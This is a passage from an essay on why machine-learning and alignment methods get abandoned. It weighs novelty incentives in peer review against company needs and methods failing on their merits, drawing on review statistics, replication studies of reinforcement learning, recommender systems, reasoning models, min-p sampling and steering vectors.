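One could accept that researchers abandon their methods early and still defend the choice. In a young field, the next idea may be much better than any existing one, and a year spent refining the current best method would be wasted if a better one replaced it.

A toy calculation shows when this defence works. Suppose each method's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it takes three months to try a method and learn its score. The best of n methods then has an average score of n/(n + 1), and trying one more raises that average by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

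| Ideas tried | Average score of the best one | Average gain from trying one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.033 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

Suppose three months of refinement would improve the best method by 0.04. Searching for new ideas is then better until the team has tried four, which takes a year, and refining is better after that.

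The answer depends on the assumptions. Searching for longer makes sense if nearly all ideas are worthless and a few are excellent, or if a new generation of models will soon make the refinements useless. Refinement becomes urgent if millions of people already depend on a system, because a better idea in three years will not help them now.

Different people can also do the searching and the refining. Delaney and colleagues argue that because nobody can reliably predict which research will succeed, funders should often back "moonshots", projects that will probably fail but would matter a lot if they worked. They also want outside funders to back different projects than companies do. Strauss and colleagues note that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies later apply and refine. If that division of labour works, universities may be right to reward novelty.

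However, the calculation assumes that the team learns each method's score. If it can't tell which idea is best and has to pick one at random, its average score stays at 0.50 whether it tries two ideas or 200. Searching helps only if somebody compares the results fairly, and Karl and colleagues say machine learning researchers have little reason to publish comparisons of existing methods. So the case for searching first is a good reason to delay a nine-month reliability study of every prototype, but not to skip the comparisons that would identify which prototypes deserve one.

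### Useful now or useful later

Under both the company-needs view and the merits view, a method succeeds if it works on current systems. Some alignment researchers think this standard is wrong, because the methods that help most with current models may not work on much more capable ones.

RLHF, for example, depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. As Delaney and colleagues explain, this becomes harder as AI systems take on work that people do not fully understand. A method could therefore succeed for years because of a condition that later disappears, and its record until then would not reveal the problem.

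In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026), who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, mostly describes how alignment researchers at the leading AI companies helped make AI more capable while believing, or at least saying, that this would make it safer. The worry about stronger systems comes up only in passing. Researchers had justified RLHF as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check, and Ngo thinks the next step more or less never came. Ngo also expects most current work on such supervision to produce useful training data for existing models without being good enough to oversee much stronger ones.

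This history somewhat supports the company-needs view, because the part of the research programme that improved chatbots flourished while the rest stalled. But Ngo's account is disputed. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it.

Ngo instead favours research that aims for deep scientific understanding. In an earlier post, *Defining alignment research*, Ngo distinguishes science, which mainly tries to understand how things work, from engineering, which mainly tries to make them work. Ngo also calls it an open question there how far techniques for handling the worst behaviour of existing models will help with more capable ones. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* applies a similar distinction to tools that answer questions about a model's internal states, since these tools may be useful without explaining how the model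 works.

But nobody can measure a method's reliability on systems that do not exist. A researcher whose method does badly today can always say that it is meant for later, and the field loses its main way of discovering that an idea is wrong. Still, some methods really are meant for later. Debate was not ready for products in 2024, so its absence from them did not show that reviewers had bad taste or that debate had failed. Anyone counting abandoned prototypes should leave such methods out, or at least count them separately.

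### Where the three explanations disagree

The explanations predict different evidence, as the table below shows. Reviewers' preferences are the weakest test, because both rival explanations could be true even if reviewers favor novelty. Methods that companies dropped are more informative, if someone recorded why. Attempts to change the rewards, such as the Alignment Journal, come closest to an experiment, because they change what researchers gain from careful work while leaving companies' needs mostly unchanged.

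| Evidence | If rewards for novelty are the main cause | If company needs are the main cause | If most methods fail on their merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Reviewers clearly prefer new methods to careful tests of old ones | Reviewers' preferences make little difference to what companies use | Reviewers reject papers more often for weak evidence than for lack of novelty |
| Repeat tests of published methods | Many methods hold up, but few people test them | Companies test the methods they want, often privately | Many results shrink or disappear against strong baselines |
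| Techniques in use | Sound methods wait until somebody has a reason to finish them | Adopted methods are cheap, fit existing training and help the product, and the company did the reliability work | Adopted methods had already beaten simpler ones in fair tests |
| Techniques dropped or never used | Researchers moved on before anybody ran a decisive test | Some methods worked but cost too much or did little for the product | Methods lost to simpler alternatives after serious effort |
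| Robotics | Demonstrations stall until somebody rewards work on dependability | Robots become dependable where customers will pay for it | Progress stays slow even with years of well-funded engineering |
| Attempts to change the rewards | More methods become dependable enough to use, and companies adopt them | Researchers publish more replications, but companies use the same methods as before | Researchers publish more negative results and rescue few methods |

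## Does machine learning peer review reward novelty?

The argument starts with the claim that reviewers prefer new methods to further tests of old ones. The main conferences do not tell reviewers to have this preference. In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS says that originality does not have to mean an entirely new method, and that a paper with new insights from evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". ICML gives its reviewers almost the same instruction. ICLR asks reviewers whether a paper contributes new knowledge and enough value to the community, and adds that a paper does not need to beat the best existing results.

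ICML reviewers score originality, soundness, presentation and significance from 1 to 4, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. ICML asks them to judge soundness separately from impact, so a paper with modest impact can still get the top soundness score. The descriptions of the two highest recommendations mention impact, evaluation and reproducibility but not originality. However, ICML gives "well-known results" as one example of a reason for a strong reject.

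So a team that ran the weapons probe on 3,000 fresh requests could submit its paper to any of the three conferences, but under their instructions a surprising result would have a much better chance than a reassuring one. If the probe missed a third of the requests in some languages and the team worked out why, that would be a new insight about an existing method. A reviewer would struggle to name a new insight if the probe worked exactly as well as its inventors had reported, however useful that result was to a company.

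The same problem affects the category that NeurIPS created for negative results. Reviewers must apply a high bar for originality, which means the result must contradict a widely held belief. The paper must also explain the failure, though it doesn't have to offer a fix. NeurIPS gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier cannot separate classes with a curved boundary between them, which would be rigorous, clear and important but unoriginal, because it would surprise nobody. A paper showing that the probe fails on long conversations could be rejected for the same reason if most researchers already suspected it, even if nobody had measured how often it happens.

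The "Use-Inspired" category might suit reliability work better. It covers papers that address a real need of people outside the NeurIPS community. These papers can use existing methods in a new setting, as long as the authors analyse why their choices worked or didn't.

### What reviewers say about novelty

Official criteria matter only if reviewers follow them. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) includes remarks about novelty from ICLR's 2026 reviews. One reviewer praised a paper for defining a completely new research problem, and another liked a paper because it was so unlike the usual ICLR submission. A third criticised a 3D object detection system as "primarily procedural integration of existing components" and said it offered no new learning formulation or analytical insight.

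The third remark is close to what critics of peer review complain about, since NeurIPS and ICML count a well-reasoned combination of existing techniques as original. But the reviewer also found no analytical insight in the paper, and might have been satisfied with an explanation of why the combination worked. A few remarks chosen as examples can't show how common an attitude is.

Conference organisers seem to think that reviewers are too quick to complain that a paper lacks novelty. Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, has let authors report reviewers who call a paper "not novel" without citing earlier work. An earlier ICLR guide told reviewers to support claims about novelty with references, and not to reject a paper just because they didn't find it interesting.

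Many complaints about novelty are specific, though. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) searched ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023 for disputes in which a reviewer named earlier work that made a paper less novel. They could identify the earlier work in 563 cases, and the paper under review had not cited it in 353 of them. A reviewer who points out that someone has already invented a paper's method is being useful, and might not object to a paper that openly retested that method.

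Reviewers also disagree about what is new. For *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal and colleagues used a language model to compare pairs of human reviews of the same paper, and it classified 63% of the pairs as reaching the same conclusion about novelty. They had picked papers whose reviews discussed novelty at length, and these papers may have been unusually contentious. For *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) started with 6,410 ICLR submissions and removed the 45% whose novelty scores differed by more than one point. Some of these papers were removed even though their reviewers agreed, because the reviewers rated two kinds of novelty differently.

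### When ICLR scored novelty separately

In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to give each paper one score for "technical novelty and significance" and another for "empirical novelty and significance". Liu and Zhai wanted to know whether these scores were a good standard for testing computer programs that rate novelty. For each score, they took the 100 highest-rated and the 100 lowest-rated papers among those on which reviewers closely agreed. The two samples overlapped, so this gave them 344 different papers.

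| Score | High-novelty papers that ICLR accepted | Low-novelty papers that ICLR rejected | Share of papers where novelty matched the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 88 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 93.5% |
| Empirical | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 97.0% |

These numbers may exaggerate how much novelty matters at ICLR, because Liu and Zhai deliberately chose extreme papers, and a fairly loose relationship can look very tight at the extremes. Suppose that novelty scores and overall ratings have a correlation of 0.6, so that novelty accounts for just over a third of the variation in ratings, and that a conference accepts the top 32% of papers. If both are normally distributed, the conference would accept about 86% of the papers in the top 3% for novelty and about 1% of those in the bottom 3%. Novelty would match the decision for about 92% of these papers. Yet for an ordinary paper, moving from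 the 40th to the 60th percentile for novelty would only raise its chance of acceptance from 22% to 35%.

The scores may not measure novelty very well either. Reviewers gave a single score for novelty and significance combined, so a paper that was new but insignificant could score low. They also entered this score on the same form as their overall rating, so they may have raised it for papers they liked or lowered it to justify a rejection they had already decided on.

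Liu and Zhai found good evidence of this kind of entanglement. Of the eight programs they compared with reviewers' scores, only RAG-Novelty came close to matching them, with correlations of 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty. RAG-Novelty gives a language model a summary of related work and has it rate a paper's novelty. When Liu and Zhai replaced each summary with one for a random other paper, the correlations hardly changed. In a separate test, they added an exact copy of a paper to the earlier work the program was supposed to consider, and the program lowered the paper's novelty rating only 28% of the time. So the program was mostly reacting to how good the title and abstract looked, and that was enough to predict reviewers' novelty scores.

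They also report that the correlations disappeared among accepted papers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the high-novelty group, which left very little variation in novelty for any program to predict.

ICLR rejected 99 out of 100 papers that every reviewer rated low on the combined scale for novelty and significance. This suggests that reviewers don't readily accept useful papers they all consider unoriginal. But it doesn't settle what happens to a reliability study, because reviewers could find such a study significant and give it a decent score on that scale.

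An experiment would better show whether reviewers reward novelty. Half the reviewers could read a version of a paper that presents its probe as a new method, while the other half read a version that presents the same results as a careful test of an existing one. Since the evidence would be identical, any difference in ratings would come from the appearance of novelty.

Researchers can also measure novelty without asking reviewers. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) measured it in ICLR submissions by how far a paper's text was from earlier papers in its field and by how unusual its combination of references was. The study was designed to test whether area chairs favour authors from prestigious institutions. Among borderline papers with the same reviewer scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower.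 Researchers could use similar measurements to test whether area chairs favour novel papers when scores are equal.

### Why other sciences seem to show the opposite

Ibrahim and colleagues don't rely heavily on their novelty measures, partly because earlier research suggests that reviewers undervalue novel work and that early citation counts understate its value. That research, a well-known line of work on other sciences, suggests the reverse of the first link.

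In *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, especially journals from distant fields. Novel papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals and to collect citations slowly, but they were more likely to become very highly cited in the long run. Since all of these papers were published, the results are only indirect evidence about how reviewers decide.

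For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau and colleagues had medical researchers evaluate grant proposals. The researchers gave lower scores to proposals that combined subjects in very unusual ways.

In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) studied submissions to 49 journals, mostly in physics. Manuscripts with more unusual combinations of references were more likely to be accepted. Manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional were also more likely to be accepted, which suggests that editors and reviewers liked papers that were mostly familiar but had something unusual in them.

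The results may differ partly because grant reviewers judge plans, while journal reviewers judge finished work. An unusual plan may well fail, and a reviewer who knows only half of the relevant subjects will struggle to estimate the risk. By the time a journal receives a manuscript, its authors know whether the idea worked, and many failed ideas never became manuscripts.

These studies also measure something different from what machine learning reviewers usually mean by novelty. Suppose a team invents a new type of activation probe, tests it on the standard datasets and cites the same 40 papers as everybody else. The method is new, but the paper would look conventional under a measure that counts unusual combinations. Another team might use insurance mathematics to work out how much testing an existing filter needs. Its paper would combine two distant fields but contain no new machine learning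 method.

A reviewer could easily object that the second paper lacks a new method and also distrust its mathematics because it comes from an unfamiliar field. So reviewers can demand novelty and be biased against it at the same time. If they do, the safest submission is a new method for a familiar problem, which describes many machine learning papers. The 3,000-request test of an old probe would have neither a new method nor an unusual idea in its favor. This is partly guesswork, because machine learning reviewers may not behave like the people who assess medical grants or physics manuscripts.

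### How much depends on the choice of reviewers

Reviewers apply their preferences inconsistently, whatever those preferences are. The most direct evidence is still the two NeurIPS experiments in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives the counts, and the table below compares them with the counts expected if each committee had accepted the same number of papers at random.

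| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 39% | 35% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepted | 51% | 49% |
| The same share if both had chosen at random | 26% | 23% |

The committees agreed much more often than chance would predict, but their agreement was far from perfect. They agreed more on which papers to reject than on which to accept. In 2021, both committees rejected 580 of the 882 papers and both accepted 99.

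ICLR has never run such an experiment, so researchers have to estimate how consistent its decisions are from public ratings. Huang used the final scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that a second committee would have changed 20% to 25% of decisions, with no clear trend over time. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, published in November 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues studied the ratings that reviewers give before any discussion and found that they have become less informative every year since 2023. In their model, the correlation between two reviewers' opinions of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027.

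These results are compatible, because reviewers tend to move closer together during discussion. Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in final scores either, but they argue that more agreement doesn't always mean better decisions. When they simulated the usual changes in scores without giving reviewers any new information, agreement went up and the selection of papers got slightly worse. Authors do sometimes correct a reviewer's mistake, so real discussions may work better than the simulated ones. Still, in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose during discussion, from 0.575 to 0.586.

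The ratings up to 2025 don't suggest that overworked reviewers have become careless, since reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before. But between 2023 and 2025, the share of ratings that meant a clear accept fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were one of the two closest to the acceptance line. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether the new submissions were more mediocre or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks.

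For 2027, ICLR had more than twice as many papers to review as the year before. It also switched from six rating levels to four, and papers had about three reviews each instead of about four. ICLR does not announce its 2027 decisions until December 9, 2026, so the following results are simulated. Having fewer rating levels and fewer reviews per paper did far more damage than the increase in noise. If ICLR repeated its 2027 review with new reviewers, only 47% of the accepted papers would get in again, compared with 32% under a random draw. Better papers would still do better, since the typical accepted paper would rank at the 75th percentile for quality and the typical rejected one at the 38th.

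None of this shows whether reviewers favour novelty, because quality here means only what reviewers agree on. If every reviewer preferred new methods to replications, the model would include that preference in its measure of quality.

### How a noisy filter can still steer research

Even if acceptance depends heavily on luck, a preference that reviewers share still changes a paper's odds. The effect adds up over several papers, so researchers have some reason to consider what reviewers like as well as what they themselves think is important.

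A simplified version of Arbuzov and colleagues' model shows by how much. Suppose three reviewers rate each paper, and the conference accepts the 32% with the best average ratings. Suppose also that reviewers like new methods, which raises their opinion of a paper that has one by half a standard deviation of quality. One standard deviation is the difference between an average paper and one at the 84th percentile. The size of this preference is invented. The first column below is for hypothetical reviewers who agree fairly well, and the second uses the estimated noise for ICLR 2027.

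| | Correlation between reviewers of 0.5 | Correlation between reviewers of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance for an average paper | 17% | 27% |
| The same paper with a bonus for a new method | 47% | 42% |
| A paper one standard deviation better than average, without the bonus | 79% | 59% |
| Expected acceptances from three average papers | 0.52 | 0.81 |

With the noisier reviewers, the bonus raises an average paper's chance of acceptance by 15 percentage points, half as much as with the more consistent reviewers. Nobody could detect this increase from one decision, but a PhD student who submits four average papers would have an 89% chance of at least one acceptance with the bonus and 72% without it. The student therefore has a good reason to present each paper as a new method.

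In the model, noisier reviewing also increases the incentive to write several papers instead of one careful one. If a student can write either one very good paper or three average ones in the same time, the good paper brings more expected acceptances when reviewers agree fairly well (0.79 against 0.52). With 2027's noise, the three average papers bring more (0.81 against 0.59). ICLR's new submission limits do little to change this, since an author can still be on 20 papers. The limit is strict only for teams in which nobody has published at a major venue, because each member can submit just one paper from such a team.

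A single reviewer who insists on a new method can also affect whether a paper is accepted. In Arbuzov and colleagues' data for 2024 and 2025, about three in ten papers that weren't withdrawn had one review well below the others. When that reviewer later raised the rating, ICLR accepted the paper 53% of the time, compared with 19% when the reviewer didn't. Some of this gap must exist because better papers are easier to defend. But authors who expect a reviewer to complain about novelty have an incentive to preempt the complaint, perhaps by adding a small new component that the paper didn't need.

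Many authors also withdraw their papers before an area chair makes a decision. In 2025, authors withdrew a quarter of the papers ICLR reviewed, including 56% of those in the lowest-scoring tenth. If a reliability study gets low initial scores because its reviewers wanted a new method, its authors may withdraw it before anyone has compared those reviews with the conference's broad definition of originality.

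This matters most to people who need their papers accepted. A student looking for a first job has to care about a 15-point difference, but an engineer at an AI company may not. The first link is therefore probably stronger for university research than for work inside companies. Some journals also don't require novelty.

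## What happens when published methods are tested again

Suppose a second team tries to reproduce the result in the weapons probe paper. The code may not run, perhaps because the inventors never released all of it. The probe may run but catch only 14 of the 20 requests. Or it may catch all 20, as the paper reported, but a simple list of suspicious words may catch all 20 too.

These outcomes mean different things to a company that wants a safeguard, though arguments about a reproducibility crisis in machine learning often mix them up. If the code doesn't run, the probe might still be excellent. If the probe catches only 14 requests, the original score was probably luck or a mistake. If a word list does just as well, the paper's result was correct, but the company doesn't need the probe.

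### Lucky runs and weak baselines

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The result depends partly on the random seed, a number that determines the system's starting weights and other random choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), so a researcher could have mistaken them for results from two different algorithms.

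There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so one striking split doesn't show how often the groups would differ that much. But five runs was at the upper end of normal practice. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five runs or fewer.

The choice of code and task also mattered. Three implementations of the TRPO algorithm averaged scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with networks of the same size, so a team could make its method look good by comparing it with the weakest of the three. Henderson and colleagues ranked four algorithms on HalfCheetah and on a simulated swimmer, and the second ranking was the exact reverse of the first. One of the four was PPO, which AI companies later used for RLHF, so a useful algorithm reached products despite unreliable comparisons in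 the literature.

Weak baselines were a bigger problem in research on recommender systems, which choose the films or products that a website shows to each user. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched the proceedings of four conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 relevant papers that proposed a neural network for making recommendations. If code or data was missing, they emailed every author and waited 30 days for a reply. They could reproduce seven of the 18. They lacked working code or usable data for the other 11, so the failure to reproduce those papers is not evidence of how good their methods were.

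They then compared the seven neural networks with simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked, after trying 35 settings for each simple method. Six of the networks often did worse than a simple method. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. On one dataset, recommending the same popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a neural network from a leading conference.

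A larger version of the study had much the same result. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) could rerun the experiments from 12 of the 26 papers they found. Simple methods beat the methods proposed in eight of those 12. When the comparison also included older machine learning methods, only one neural network was clearly better than its rivals, and only on one dataset.

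The researchers retuned the older methods but mostly kept the neural networks' published settings. This was reasonable because the networks' inventors had already chosen those settings for the same datasets. It also put as much effort into the baseline as into the new method, as the original papers should have done.

Two of the best simple methods had appeared at leading conferences, but few papers cited them and hardly any used them as baselines. This supports the novelty argument, because researchers neglected simple methods that worked while publishing new ones that were no better. But since the new methods were no better, finishing them would have been a waste of time. The field lacked a fair comparison, which would have taken much less work than a full reliability study.

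### Rebuilding a method from its description

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to rebuild the methods in 255 papers without looking at the original code. Raff wrote new programs, so this is closer to replication than to reproduction. A paper usually passed if the new program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) passed. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and newer ones were no more or less likely to pass than older ones.

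Raff rarely suspected that the results in the other 93 papers were false. More often, a paper left out a step or setting, or its notation was unclear. Whether the original team had released its code made no significant difference, presumably because code can't make up for a vague description if the person reproducing the work doesn't read it.

Help from the authors seemed to matter a lot. Raff emailed authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Some of this difference may have other causes, since people who answer emails may also write clearer papers, and a reply may have encouraged Raff to keep trying. Still, it suggests that methods become harder to reproduce when researchers move on quickly. If the student who built the weapons probe has started a new job and no longer answers questions about it, the next team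 may never get it to work.

Raff's success rate could be higher or lower than the rate for machine learning as a whole. Many of the papers described well-known algorithms that other people had already rebuilt, which made them easier to reproduce. But Raff made every attempt alone, and a specialist might have succeeded where Raff failed. One attempt took four and a half years, on and off. Raff also never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computing cluster, which is a bad sign for safety research on large models.

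### When the test data leaks

Leakage happens when information from the test gets into the training data, or when the model can use information it would not have in practice. If the probe's inventors had trained it on rewordings of the 20 test requests, its perfect score would be little evidence that it works on new requests. Rerunning the original code would give the same score, so that alone isn't enough to detect leakage.

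In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields that use machine learning as a tool. They also re-tested models that predict civil wars, because researchers believed that complex machine learning models were far better at this than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better.

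Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. This total does not give an error rate, because the list includes only fields where someone has already found a problem. The share of papers affected by leakage also varies widely among those fields. The 2022 version lists 11 of 58 papers in one review of software engineering, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and all 17 in satellite imaging.

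### Recent gains that disappeared

Newer research on language models has had similar problems. After DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, many small teams used reinforcement learning to try to improve mathematical reasoning in small models based on it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested these models with the same software and hardware.

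AIME 2024, a common test, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on this and two other tests, changing only the random seed, and the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Moving one model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to eight points.

Suppose two models are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of five points. If a team runs each model once, the new one will look at least five points better about 24% of the time. If the team runs each model ten times and compares the averages, this will happen only about 1% of the time. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small, and their own averages over ten runs include these:

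| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B (the starting model) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, despite reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. FastCuRL improved on the 2024 questions, but not significantly on the 2025 ones. Of the models other teams had built on DeepSeek's smallest one, only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the tests.

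Training a model on worked solutions from a larger one produced gains that held up on new questions. Reinforcement learning also helped models that had no earlier reasoning training, though usually less than their developer's standard training did. The study covers only fairly small models, so it is poor evidence about reinforcement learning at large AI companies, which can do far more training and testing.

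### A highly rated paper under re-examination

Flawed comparisons can also impress reviewers. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a sampling rule decides which words it may choose from. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, a rule that excludes words whose probability is too low relative to the most likely word's. The paper argued that min-p produced better and more varied text than older rules. It had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, which selected it for an oral presentation.

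Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence in the original min-p paper and disagreed with nearly all of its conclusions. The original study had asked people to rate text from min-p and two older rules, but the paper left out the ratings for one of the older rules, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues restored the missing ratings and made 12 comparisons, using only the half of the study in which the rules had settings meant to give more varied text. Min-p was significantly better in five comparisons, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

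The correction they used is strict. If min-p had no advantage, chance would produce fewer than one significant result in 12 tests on average, so five significant results are some evidence of a real advantage in certain settings, but not enough to support the paper's claim that min-p was consistently better. Nguyen and colleagues responded to the criticism with a second human study. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p did better in that study only at settings where its text was worse than it could have been at others.

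They also used about 6,000 hours of processor time to test the rules on a set of mathematics problems. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others when each rule received the same amount of tuning. In one of the original paper's experiments, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as its main rival and ten times as much as the simplest rule.

Three of the four reviewers and the area chair had also praised the paper's claim that more than 54,000 GitHub projects used min-p. The number came from a search for the text "min-p", which produced many false matches, and Nguyen and colleagues removed the claim after Schaeffer and colleagues asked about it. The reviewers were wrong about the evidence, but they were rewarding practical use as well as novelty, which does not fit the simplest version of the novelty argument.

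Baker had shared min-p with open-source hobbyists, and several popular software packages now offer it as an option, although this doesn't show how many people choose it. Adding an option to a package takes little work, so developers had no strong reason to wait for a fair test. If methods were adopted on their merits, those in use should already have beaten simpler ones, and min-p is a small counterexample.

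### Checking papers with AI agents

Rerunning experiments has become much easier because AI agents can now do most of the work. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to pick a paper from the conference, have a coding agent test its claims, and publish a log for an automated judge to assess. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge marked at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and at least one as falsified or contested in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

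These percentages are hard to interpret. The papers contained about 16 claims each on average, so verifying one claim is only weak support for a paper, and a falsified claim may be minor. If every claim were true and the agents tested them all, a 1.6% error rate would lead them to reject at least one claim in 23% of papers. Different teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers. In one case, an agent had compared running times in different units, so the organisers withdrew its finding that the paper was wrong.

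In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) tried to distinguish failed checks from faulty papers. They audited 36 papers from the STAI-X conference before publication. Each paper's authors first filled in a checklist of what their code could reproduce and how long it would take to run. An agent then checked 133 tables and figures.

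The agent's checks were unsuccessful for 85 of the 133 results, or 64%. It judged that 68 of these gave the authors nothing to fix, for reasons such as private data or experiments that take too long to rerun. That left 17 results, or 13% of the total. Three of the 48 successful checks also revealed something that needed an explanation or a repair. After human review, Dong and colleagues raised 20 issues with ten papers' authors. They later closed all 20, although they could not fully confirm every result.

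The 13% figure may be too low because the agent took the authors' explanations into account, and further experiments showed that what authors wrote on the checklist could change its judgements. A team that wrongly described a result as too expensive to rerun might therefore not have received a request.

The result of an automated check also depends on what counts as success. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests how well agents can reproduce machine learning papers. Under its rules, a claim that one method beats another can pass if the new method wins by a single percentage point. This is a sensible test of the claim as written, but if the two methods are equally good, the new one will win about half the time. A pass may therefore be weak evidence that the new method is better unless the agent repeats the experiment with several seeds.

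### Who checks alignment papers

Navaie's pilot study is still the most direct count of independent checks in alignment research. None of the ten papers it covered cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break the paper's central claim. Four of the papers were about RLHF, three about red-teaming (deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses) or other safety testing, two about interpretability, and one about robustness. The 95% interval for the true share of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%.

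That interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in classification, and Navaie classified the papers alone. The pilot also has no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, so it can't show that alignment research gets fewer checks than the rest of the field. A larger study is under way, with at least 30 papers and two people classifying them.

Nine of the ten papers in the pilot discussed their limitations properly, but only one released enough material to count as transparent. Four papers, the three on red-teaming and safety testing and the one on robustness, reported how their method performed in the worst case or under attack. None of the RLHF or interpretability papers did. Attackers may well try to get around those methods too, so a company would want to know how they perform in the worst case.

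One error in RLHF research lasted for years. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, an influential 2020 OpenAI paper, included a formula for how much a model's output changes when the model writes several answers and keeps the one with the best score. Later researchers used the formula to study what happens when a model pursues a flawed score too far. According to *Position*, the proposal for a refutations track, the formula gives only an upper limit, and nobody seems to have checked whether the correct value would change those later results. The correction might make no difference, but researchers would get little credit for checking.

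### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal states. Researchers often find one by comparing the model's states on two sets of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. They then add the vector to the model's states as it runs to push it towards honesty. This takes little compute and no retraining, so it would be an attractive safeguard if it worked reliably.

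*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested vectors for dozens of behaviours on two open models. A vector that worked on average could have little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Part of a vector's effect could come from irrelevant patterns, such as a preference for answers with a particular label. Many vectors still worked when the prompt changed, but vectors for several behaviours failed after a reasonable change of wording.

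NeurIPS accepted this study, although reliability studies of this sort are supposed to be missing from the literature. Its surprising result about a popular method probably helped it get accepted.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with stronger baselines on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Telling the model what to do in a prompt worked better than any method that changed its internal states, and fine-tuning (training the model further) came next. For detecting a concept instead of producing it, simple methods that read the model's internal states did best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

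*AxBench* also introduced its own steering method, so it offered something new to reviewers who wanted novelty. Some of the same researchers then published another method in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It narrowed the gap with prompting and kept working in some cases where users could get round instructions in a prompt. The fair comparison led to a better method within months, which is consistent with Stewart and Plotkin's model. The original steering vectors had looked unfinished, but spending a year refining them before comparing them with prompting would have been a poor use of time.

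### Unlearning and other defences

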